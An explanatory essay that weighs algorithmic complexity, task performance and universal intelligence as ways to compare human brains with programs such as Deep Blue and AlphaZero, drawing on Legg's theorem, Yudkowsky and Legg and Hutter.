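# Is algorithmic complexity a fair way to compare human and machine intelligence?

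## The claim, and what "algorithmic complexity" means

Comparisons of human and machine intelligence often start from a game. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, the top Go player of the previous decade, by four games to one. Some people replied that such results show little about intelligence, because the human brain runs a far more complex algorithm than any game program. Algorithmic complexity, an exact measure from computer science, seems to fit this reply. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A brain would presumably score far higher than a chess program, but it is less obvious that a higher score means greater intelligence.

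After the 1997 match, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) observed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were "rushing to assure us that Deep Blue is not actually intelligent". The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, in his part of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, called computers "really quite dumb" and contrasted them with 500 million years of evolution. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in The Spokesman-Review in 1996 after an earlier match, had decided that chess did not require thought after all. Others held that brute-force search was nothing like Kasparov's thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, writing that, so far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is a massively parallel search engine too.

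None of these is quite the reply about algorithms. After the Go result, an AI researcher came closer in The Conversation's *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence*, remarking that no science will come up with a simple algorithm that explains the brain. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong came closer still in the thread *Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving*, writing that AlphaGo plays Go better than almost every human yet is "definitely less complex than a human mind". The commenter was using the example to show that a better program need not be a more complex one, not to defend the brain.

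### The argument in steps

No single author has set the argument out in full. Pieced together from remarks like these, it has four premises.

1. A program plays chess or Go better than the best humans do.
2. A brain and a program each have an algorithmic complexity, and the two values stand on one scale.
3. On that scale the brain's value is far higher than the program's.
4. Of two systems, the one with far higher algorithmic complexity is far more intelligent, whatever the two score at any single game.

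Conclusion: the brain is still far more intelligent than the program that beat it.

Both sides accept the first premise, but the conclusion depends only on the other three. The third has at least one scholarly advocate. In *Information Processing and Algorithmic Complexity*, the cognitive scientist Pauli Salo argues that the human mind is "truly complex" in the technical sense, while a search program for chess is very simple.

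Outright statements of the fourth premise are harder to find, but a similar claim appears in the debate over whether an AI could keep improving itself. A commenter on the post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and rejects the claim that "a more intelligent program p2 necessarily has more complexity than a less intelligent p1". This is the converse of premise 4, and it supports a weaker conclusion. If more intelligence always brings more complexity, a brain that is more complex than a program cannot be less intelligent than it. But the two could still be equally intelligent, and the claim doesn't establish the size of any gap in intelligence.

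### How the two kinds of program choose a move

In the opening, Deep Blue could take moves from a stored "book", which Seirawan and colleagues said probably held tens of thousands of game trees. After that it built a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. At the end of each line, a hand-written formula scored the position. The formula's weights changed with the type of position, so a bishop might count for more with some pawn arrangements than with others. The machine then worked back up the tree, assuming each side would pick its best move, and played the move with the highest score. Methods for skipping hopeless lines left perhaps four or five moves to examine at each step, but Deep Blue still examined about 100 million positions a second according to Simon and Munakata, or 200 million according to Seirawan.

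AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has no hand-written evaluation. It starts with the rules of the game and a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then follows lines of play, mostly through the moves that look best so far, and averages the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. The program plays the move that the search tried most often. In training, AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' results.

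AlphaGo, the predecessor, used separate networks for the two jobs and also learned from human games. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* show that one network reduces the breadth of the search and the other reduces its depth. The network that proposes moves, used alone, played only at the level of a human amateur, according to Quanta Magazine.

### The shortest program

Strings of symbols are the easiest objects to begin with. Fix a programming language or, what comes to the same thing, a universal computer U, called the reference machine. The algorithmic complexity K(x) of a string x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

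K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Three strings, each a million symbols long, illustrate the measure. The lengths below are rough figures for Python programs, at eight bits per character.

| String | What the program does | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 7, a million times | Prints "7" times a million | 16 characters, about 130 bits |
| The first million digits of pi | Adds up a series for pi in whole-number arithmetic and prints the total | 100 characters, about 800 bits |
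| A million coin tosses, as 0s and 1s | Prints a stored copy of the sequence | 1,000,000 bits and a short instruction |

Somebody might find shorter programs for the first two strings, but the coin tosses almost certainly have none, because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. Fewer than one sequence in half a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. The digits of pi look just as patternless and pass many statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can generate them, so by this measure they are not random.

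The string with no pattern is therefore the most complex of the three. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that the mathematical term differs from the everyday word, which suggests a huge machine full of gears. He estimates that a program that prints the whole universe might need only about 500 bits, the length of its laws of physics. A program that prints only one planet in that universe needs far more, because it must also specify where to find the planet.

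Algorithmic complexity is measured on strings, so applying it to a chess player requires representing the player as a string, such as a table of its moves. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a table with a move for each one exists in principle, and its complexity can stand for the player's. A long table can still have low complexity. Salo's *Conceptual and Computational Intractability* gives the example of a table that pairs every odd number with 1 and every even number with 0, which a short program that tests for oddness can reproduce however long the table grows. For a brain, it is much less clear whether to measure its responses, its wiring, or the genome it grew from.

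No program can compute K for every string. The obvious method is to run all programs in order of length and stop at the first one that prints x. It fails because some programs run forever, and no general test separates those from programs that are merely slow. (With a time limit the method does work, as a commenter in the LessWrong thread points out, but then it finds only the shortest program that finishes within the limit.)

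Another argument rules out cleverer methods as well. Suppose a program of 10 million bits could compute K. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose K is above a billion. But no program shorter than a billion bits can print that string, so the 10-million-bit program cannot exist.

Anyone can still find a program that prints x and measure its length, which gives an upper bound on K. A compressed file together with its decompressor is one such program. The bound can be very loose. As plain text, a million digits of pi take up a million bytes. An ordinary compressor can exploit only the fact that they are all digits, so it reduces them to a little over 400,000 bytes at best, while the program in the table takes about 100. Nobody could tell from the compressed file how much shorter a description might be.

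The value also depends on the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for pi, the second program in the table shrinks to a few characters. But any universal machine can imitate any other. Take a program in language V, put in front of it an interpreter for V written in language U, and U will run it. It follows that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters and stays the same whatever x is. This is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin established independently in the 1960s. For longer and longer strings the constant matters less and less, though the theorem sets no limit on how large it may be beside the difference between one brain and one program.

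### What the term does not measure

K does not depend on running time, as *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* also notes. The pi program needs more than three million rounds of arithmetic on numbers about a million digits long, but this does not raise its complexity. A separate quantity, logical depth, is the time that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce the object. The physicist Giorgio Parisi (2005) introduces both quantities in *Complexity and intelligence*. The digits of pi have low complexity and high depth, while a record of coin tosses has high complexity and little depth because its program only copies it out.

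Algorithmic complexity doesn't measure computing power either. Faster processors let Deep Blue examine more positions in its three minutes per move without changing the length of its program. Memory also adds little complexity if it starts out empty or filled by a simple rule. One commenter on *Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving* argues that replacing an unimaginably large number of artificial neurons in a machine's specification with an incomparably larger number adds only a few bits.

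The number of parameters in a neural network (mostly weights), multiplied by the bits per weight, gives only an upper bound on the network's complexity. Salo observes that a typical network looks intricate but needs only a short piece of code for one artificial neuron, an instruction to copy it everywhere, and a rule that sets pseudo-random connections. Similarly, a few hundred characters of code can generate a billion random-looking weights. Training, however, can put information from the data into the weights. Salo allows for this possibility but writes that it never happens, which is no longer safe to assume for networks trained on large amounts of data.

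Complexity can also refer to the game itself. In *Complexity of Chess versus Go*, a 2016 forum thread, the Go player RobertJasiek estimates it very roughly as M^L, where M is the average number of legal moves and L the average length of a game. With the usual averages, this gives about 10^123 for chess and 10^360 for Go. Another player objected that a game could have any number of possible positions and still have a trivial winning strategy, and proposed counting the bytes in the smallest program that plays at a given level. A third pointed out that this number would be small for both games, because exhaustive search is a short program, though a hopelessly slow one. Saariluoma and Salo, in *Computational Complexity and Mental Content*, reach the same result for chess. They also ask how short a program could be if it were allowed only a little computation, and suspect that no short one would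 exist. The length of the shortest program under such a limit is a different quantity from K, so anyone making a claim about the complexity of human chess needs to specify which of the two they mean.

### Three candidate measures

The two main alternatives to algorithmic complexity for comparing a brain with a machine are task performance and learning efficiency. Task performance is how well a system does on a stated set of tasks, regardless of how it works inside. If Go is the only task, the match score is enough to compare AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, but it isn't enough for a wider set of tasks. Learning efficiency is how much new skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and the experience it gets. AlphaZero's millions of practice games count against it on this measure, whereas a match result doesn't take them into account.

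## The case for complexity as the measure

A record of coin tosses has very high algorithmic complexity and no intelligence, so anyone who defends premise 4 has to explain why complexity should count for more in a brain. The best explanation is that a brain needs its complexity to handle many kinds of problems. A program needs little machinery to play chess, which presents only one kind. A person has to cope with chess, traffic, grammar, illness and other people's moods, which have so little in common that the machinery for one is not much use for the others. If that is right, complexity indicates how many different situations a system can handle, and a brain far more complex than Deep Blue can probably handle far more of them.

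*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes the point about single tasks exact. It measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest of the best-performing policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A game with short rules can't be very difficult by this measure if running time isn't counted, because exhaustive search is a short program. But a complicated environment can also be easy, if it rewards the same simple action every time. So a wide range of situations requires a complex policy only when the situations call for different responses.

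Salo observes that computer models of human thought, both those built from explicit rules and neural networks, have tended either to work in one narrow domain or to need impossible amounts of computation as the domain widens. He suspects that they all contained too little information and had to make up for it with computation. He imagines Martian scientists who know nothing of chess and collect examples of good human moves. The short rule they could find behind the moves is exhaustive search, but a human player can't be using it, because he considers only a few continuations. Salo concludes that the player must rely on a large store of irregular information.

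He offers this as speculation, and he was writing about the models of his day. Later language models fit it fairly well, since they have a much wider range than those models and training has put a great deal of information into their weights.

### Many parts or one simple algorithm

The idea that intelligence is rich in content predates all of these programs' victories. In the 1970s and 1980s, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky developed his "Society of Mind" theory, in which a mind is made up of many processes, each simple but very different from the others. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, arguing that the power of intelligence comes from diversity and not from a single principle. The economist Robin Hanson likewise regards minds as collections of many parts.

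Michael Nielsen quotes Minsky in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, and reviews the evidence on both sides. In Minsky's favour, the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, and many have their own functions, which seem to be the same in everybody. Psychologists have found complex behaviours common to all cultures, such as music, dance, swear words and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Much specialised behaviour therefore seems to be built in, and one might expect each behaviour to need its own explanation.

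Nielsen doesn't find this compelling. He points out that Newton's theory of gravitation explained the motions of comets, planets and stars with one set of principles, although they move in very different ways and expecting such a theory in the 16th century would have been foolishly optimistic. Differences between brain regions could also come from shared principles. He adds that the genome holds far too little information to list the brain's connections, so it can specify only a broad plan.

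Nielsen's experimental evidence comes from ferrets. A team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur reported in 2000 that it had rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region then developed structures typical of the visual cortex, including a map, less orderly than usual, of cells that respond to different orientations. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. The brain's visual and auditory regions may therefore use the same learning principles. But the tests covered only very crude aspects of vision, and Nielsen calls the support limited.

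He favours the idea of a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because he thinks optimists discover more, but he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a really short program for it, say of up to a thousand lines.

Premise 4 is supported if Minsky is right, since every extra ability would then require extra parts and extra bits. A short algorithm with the full range of human abilities would refute the premise. An intermediate position is that a short learning algorithm accumulates content as it gains experience. The newborn system would then be simple and the experienced one complex, so both sides could be right, each about a different stage of the system.

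### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no simple program can learn to predict everything up to a high level of complexity. This theorem challenges the hope for a simple algorithm, and it is the main technical support for the link between a program's complexity and the range of things it can learn to predict.

The setting is a guessing game with an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It must always reach an answer, but it can use unlimited time and memory. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it forever, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

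A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the first million guesses. This example doesn't show that some better short program could learn every sequence up to a million bits of complexity.

Legg first constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier bits. For a predictor that always guesses 0, the sequence is all 1s. The table shows what happens when someone tries to fix that predictor.

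| The predictor's rule | Its first eight guesses | The sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 … |
| Say 0 first, then repeat the last bit | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| Say 0 twice, then repeat the bit before the last | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |

The second rule learns the sequence that defeated the first, and the third learns the sequences that defeated the first two. But each rule still has a sequence on which its every guess is wrong. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), describes a short program that learns every sequence that eventually settles into a repeating pattern, however long the pattern. The sequence that defeats this program therefore never settles into a repeating pattern.

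The next step is to ask how complex the defeating sequence is. A program that prints it needs a copy of the predictor, plus a few instructions to run the predictor and flip each answer. Write p for the predictor, ω for the sequence that defeats it and c for the length of those few instructions, which is the same for every predictor. Then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn ω, so ω can't be one of those sequences, and K(ω) must be greater than n. Putting the two facts together gives

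n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c.

For example, if the extra instructions take 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 999,800 bits.

Random guesses don't get round this. A program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to name and print that one, and the predictor then does no better than coin tossing. A learning agent also has to predict which actions will bring rewards, so Legg extends the conclusion to agents: very powerful ones are necessarily complex. In the thesis he writes that the result "puts an end to our hope" of an extremely general yet fairly simple prediction algorithm. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, draw the similar conclusion that no learning program that can actually run will be able to learn all computable data.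 (Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, has a short definition and does learn every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out.)

### What the theorem supports

The theorem makes complexity necessary for range. It doesn't make it sufficient, and a small change to the predictor that always says 0 is enough to see why. Give it a stored list of a million coin tosses to read out as its first million guesses, and let it say 0 from then on. Its complexity rises to about a million bits, but it still learns only the sequences that end in unbroken 0s, exactly as before. (Code that never affects a guess wouldn't raise the figure here, because Legg counts the shortest program with the same behaviour. In a measure of the program as written, that code would count too.)

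The theorem therefore helps with only half of the comparison between a brain and a chess program. Low complexity limits the range of sequences a predictor can learn, so a short chess program can't be a general predictor, but high complexity doesn't show that a brain is one. People fall far short of the theorem's condition, which is the ability to learn every simple sequence. For example, a pseudo-random number generator can be a short program, yet somebody who just watched its output would not normally learn to predict it. A brain therefore doesn't need the complexity that the theorem requires of predictors that meet the condition.

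No one could establish such a range by proof, either. Legg shows that above some value of n, which he puts in the order of 1,000, a fixed system of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the theorem requires to be complex. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

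The theorem also takes no account of how fast a predictor learns, whereas humans have to learn within a lifetime. A predictor that makes a trillion mistakes and then no more counts as having learned the sequence, just like one that makes only two.

The bits that the theorem requires need not resemble knowledge either. Legg shows that the bound is almost exact by constructing a predictor that learns everything up to complexity n and is only slightly more complex than n. The predictor runs all programs of length up to n side by side and looks for one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs never print enough bits, and no general test can identify them in advance, so the predictor has no rule for when to stop waiting. Legg solves this by building in one number, h, the count of programs up to length n that print forever.

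With n = 3, for instance, there are 15 possible programs, counting the empty one. Suppose five of them print forever. To guess the eleventh bit, the predictor runs all 15 until five have printed eleven bits, picks the first of those five whose first ten bits match the sequence, and guesses that program's eleventh bit. Early on, the five may include a program that prints a few bits and then stalls, but eventually they include only the programs that print forever.

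For large n, the number h takes up about n bits, and the rest of the predictor is short. So nearly all of the complexity in this extremely general predictor is a count of programs. That count contains no facts about language, physics or other people, and it isn't what Minsky had in mind when he described intelligence as diverse. The theorem gives no reason to think that the brain's complexity is of this kind, or that the brain's kind of complexity would make a predictor this general.

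### Program length or running time

Legg's theorem already gives predictors unlimited running time, so extra time can't replace the missing bits. But a short predictor is enough if it has to learn only sequences that can be produced in a reasonable time. Legg proves that one fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program prints within 2^n steps, once n is large enough. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and guesses the next bit from the first program left on its list. It doesn't need the number h because it runs each program for a limited number of steps.

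Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that the short predictor can learn any sequence our universe could generate. By one estimate, the universe has performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history, and 2^n exceeds that for every n above 400. But the predictor is far too slow to run in our universe. After only 200 bits, it would need about 2^402 steps, or 10^121, to make a single guess. Hibbard says it is an open question whether a predictor with the same range could be fast enough to use.

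Complexity could also include running time. Legg favours this in his thesis, remarking that people wouldn't usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run. He also notes that his theorem still holds under this measure. Flipping a bit takes hardly any time, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is still only slightly more complex than the predictor itself, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must then have at least roughly that complexity itself. But that complexity can come from its length or its running time, so the theorem no longer rules out a short program that learns a very wide range of sequences.

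This fits Salo's account of chess, in which the program searches and the human player relies on memory. How much this difference changes the comparison depends on how heavily a measure weighs running time against program length. Computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the time adds one bit. At the lower estimate of its speed, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions per move, or roughly 2^34. Even if each position took a thousand steps, the search would add only about 44 bits. Deep Blue would therefore remain almost as simple as before by Levin's measure, and only a measure that gave running time much more weight would narrow the gap between Deep Blue and the brain.

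Other work emphasizes time from the start. Hibbard turns prediction into a contest between a predictor and an evader, a program that sees the predictor's guesses and tries to avoid matching them. He proves that either side can always win in the long run if it has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents. In his software experiments, each side learned with a look-up table that grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the computing resources, though more frequent random moves could prevent this. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops a measure of intelligence from the same game. It rates an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats grow, without regard to program length.

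### Knowledge of the world

A more recent theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the idea that an agent needs knowledge to achieve a wide range of goals. It concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, which it must achieve in order, and some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. If the agent's chance of success on every goal is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance, then the probabilities that govern the environment can be worked out from its choices.

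To see how, imagine a robot whose attempts to open a door succeed with some unknown probability. Offer it a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot will go for the likelier one, and its choice shows on which side of about 0.3 the probability lies. Other thresholds narrow the value down further. For a transition with probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

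√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and at most 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 101 steps. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals for the next moment. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

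Unlike the number h, these bits are knowledge of the world. This result is also evidence against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations of it. The result supports premise 4 more than any other so far, because an agent with many long-term goals in a complicated world must contain a correspondingly complicated model.

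However, complexity depends on the environment. If a few rules generate all the probabilities, as in a board game, a perfect model of them can be very short. Two agents with equally good models of the same world may also differ in complexity because one stores a lot of irrelevant detail. The theorem sets a minimum complexity for both but doesn't rank agents above that minimum.

Legg went on to measure intelligence by an agent's success rather than its complexity. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with Marcus Hutter, rates an agent across many environments and uses complexity only to decide how much each environment counts.

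### Can a mind create a more complex one?

In debates about AI, some people also use the link between complexity and intelligence to argue that a machine cannot improve itself beyond a certain point. Their argument relies on a limit on closed systems, which Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates with a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner after a set number of generations. The winner may look very intricate, but the program is a complete description of it, so the winner's algorithmic complexity can't exceed the program's length. On this argument, a mind cut off from the outside world cannot create one more complex than itself, and therefore cannot create a more intelligent one.

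Yudkowsky accepts the fact about complexity but rejects the conclusion about intelligence. Defenders of that conclusion can cite a result on the halting problem, the task of telling which programs eventually stop. If a solver gets this right for all programs up to a certain size, that size is at most the solver's own complexity plus a small constant. They infer that a more complex solver could solve more problems. Yudkowsky calls this a non-sequitur, because the result gives only an upper limit on what a solver of a given size can do. A machine of size 500 might in principle handle all programs up to about size 500, but he would be astonished if one managed even size 50. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a mind would also raise its complexity without improving its mathematics. The same objection applies to inferring premise 4 from Legg's theorem.

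He also describes a case in which the more complex thing is the less capable one. A 400-bit program simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation spanning countless galaxies. Everything in that universe, taken together, has a complexity of 400 bits. The person who wrote the program is far more complex, just as one planet is more complex than the universe around it, but hardly anybody would call the person more powerful than the civilisation. The example depends on unlimited computing power, so a defender of premise 4 could reply that it doesn't apply to machines that have to finish in a reasonable time.

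AlphaZero is harder to set aside in this way. If its random starting weights came from an ordinary random number generator, anyone could in principle reproduce the trained weights from the training program, the rules of the game, the generator's starting value and the length of the training. However many weights there are, their complexity can't be much greater than the length of that description. (Random variation in the hardware would add bits without improving play.) Within that limit, and in a practical amount of time, the program went from making random moves to playing better than any human.

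## The case for task performance as the measure

People judge each other's intelligence by what they do. A teacher marks the exam paper, an employer looks at the work, and a chess federation counts wins and losses. None of them inspects the brain or asks how long a program would have to be to reproduce it. Those who favour task performance would judge machines the same way. In their view, a complex brain doesn't make up for worse performance.

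A critic can reply that people judge each other's intelligence without inspecting their brains only because human brains are so alike. Someone who plays chess well can almost always hold a conversation and cross a road too, so skill at one task is a sign of many others. Deep Blue played chess well but could do neither. Defenders of task performance can accept this and argue that machines should be tested on the other tasks as well.

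### Turing's test

Alan Turing (1950) gave the view its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his test, human judges hold typed conversations without knowing whether a person or a computer is answering. If they can't reliably tell the two apart, the computer counts as intelligent. Turing pointed out that nobody can observe another person's thinking either, so people politely assume that everybody thinks. According to Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*, he turned to a test because he saw how hard it would be to define intelligence directly.

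Legg and Hutter agree with Turing's principle but find several faults in his test. A machine has to hide how fast it can do arithmetic and may have to fake typing errors, so the test rewards resemblance to people more than intelligence. The result also depends on the judges, and at least one person has failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. And a pass or a fail doesn't show how much progress a machine has made.

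These complaints concern Turing's choice of task. A more general objection is that a machine could pass any test of outward behaviour by using a vast table of stored answers. Dowe's remedy is to also require a compressed representation of the subject matter. The judgement would then depend partly on the machine's internals again, but in the opposite direction to premise 4. If two machines gave the same answers, the one that needed fewer bits would have the better claim to intelligence.

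### Deep Blue without the brain scan

Writing within days of Kasparov's defeat, McDermott first agrees that Deep Blue is not actually intelligent, because it is so narrow. It can win a game of chess, but it can't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it has just won. By the end of the piece, he calls it a "little bit" intelligent, since it knows a tremendous amount about a very narrow area. Both verdicts depend on the range of things Deep Blue can do, and neither refers to the complexity of its program. They differ over whether a narrow range rules out intelligence or only limits it.

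McDermott disputes the argument that Deep Blue has no intelligence at all because it searches "blindly". He replies that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, because otherwise it would leave intelligence unexplained. Each neuron in a brain presumably performs operations as blind as Deep Blue's.

McDermott also doesn't trust people's reports of how they think. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right one "just occurs" to him and observers call it insight. A computer that made the same comparisons would have to list them, and the process would look laborious. McDermott thinks that if one process produces intelligent results, so does the other. He adds that denying Deep Blue any real thought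 about chess makes as little sense as denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings stay still.

Ten years after the match, Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review and denied that there was any evidence of a difference in kind. He conceded that the two searched the tree of possible games very differently. Kasparov could recognise and ignore whole regions that Deep Blue had to go through one line at a time. But Deep Blue also reused earlier work when it recognised a type of dead end, and both took calculated risks about what to leave out. Much of Deep Blue's analysis came from its designers, and much of Kasparov's came from the players, coaches and books that had taught him. Dennett argued that crediting Kasparov with "intuition" only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he arrives at his moves.

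Dennett's argument is more vulnerable than McDermott's because it depends on what nobody knew about Kasparov's brain, and better neuroscience could overturn it. Even on present knowledge, a defender of premise 4 can accept that both players search and still say that the human relies on a much larger store of patterns, as Salo suspects. No such discovery would undermine McDermott's airplane analogy, because it concerns what the machine achieves, however it does so. In an answer on AskPhilosophers (2014) about a computer that plays perfect chess, William Rapaport also mentions the view that the inner workings may not matter. He still doubts that an agent that could only play chess would count as intelligent in any general sense.

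### Breadth instead of complexity

The performance view can also explain why Deep Blue's victory proves so little. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A defender of the brain can point to this difference without comparing the complexity of the two algorithms.

The rival view has supporters. Horst (2002), in *A Native Intelligence Metric for Artificial Systems*, defines "native intelligence" as the specified complexity in the information content of an artificial system, which he represents as a finite string of bits. This is closer to premise 4 than most remarks about Deep Blue are, although his metric uses an argument about eliminating chance and is not simply algorithmic complexity. But Horst recognises a second kind, "performance intelligence", which is achieving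 goals in a complicated environment. The reply about the brain tries to infer the second kind from the first, which requires a further argument.

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence only by performance. They give an agent no credit for looking intelligent on the inside or for using fewer resources. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, a larger or more intricate brain with the same abilities would earn no extra credit.

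Measuring breadth of ability requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. IQ tests use one such list, but psychologists chose the tasks for people, and the scores only rank a person within a group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that would work for a fly, a human or a program, so they included every task that a computer could set.

### Universal intelligence

In their formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In chess, for example, the environment would consist of the rules and an opponent, and it would pay a reward for a win. An environment's rewards may never add up to more than 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The agent's universal intelligence is then

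Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded rewards. K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in the environment's shortest description halves its weight. K measures the environment and never the agent. The agent affects the result only through the rewards it collects.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because an infinite number of environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones to reward Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that habitually expected such complicated patterns would do badly on average when simple environments count for more.

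A toy case with five environments shows how the sum scores a narrow program. The narrow program gets full marks in the most complex environment and zero in the four simple ones, where a general program does moderately well.

| Complexity of the environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
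| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **about 0.0002** | **about 0.28** |

The generalist's total is more than a thousand times the specialist's. An agent that earned 0.001 in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would still have a slightly higher total than the specialist. Neither total would change if the specialist's own shortest program were a billion bits long and the generalist's only a thousand.

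Legg and Hutter also judge Deep Blue's universal intelligence to be very low. They rank it below an agent that does little more than record in a table which rewards followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten, this agent takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue can exploit none. A programmer could write this agent in a few lines, far fewer than Deep Blue needed. If universal intelligence is the right measure, premise 4 is false, because the far simpler program is more intelligent.

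The same examples show why the premise seems plausible. Legg and Hutter improve the table-keeper by letting it remember two steps instead of one, so that it can learn to alternate between two actions. They then let it plan. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. The agent never chooses to climb if it considers only the next reward, but it does once it can add up the next two. Every improvement adds something to the program, so complexity and intelligence rise together, but the extra score comes from the new behaviour.

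AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it, so it doesn't conflict with Legg's theorem.

Switching to this measure may not help people who want to defend the brain. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score, but they suggest that the brain's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. The weights make this a serious possibility, because a single environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of less than one part in 10^30, and anything resembling a human workplace would presumably need many more bits.

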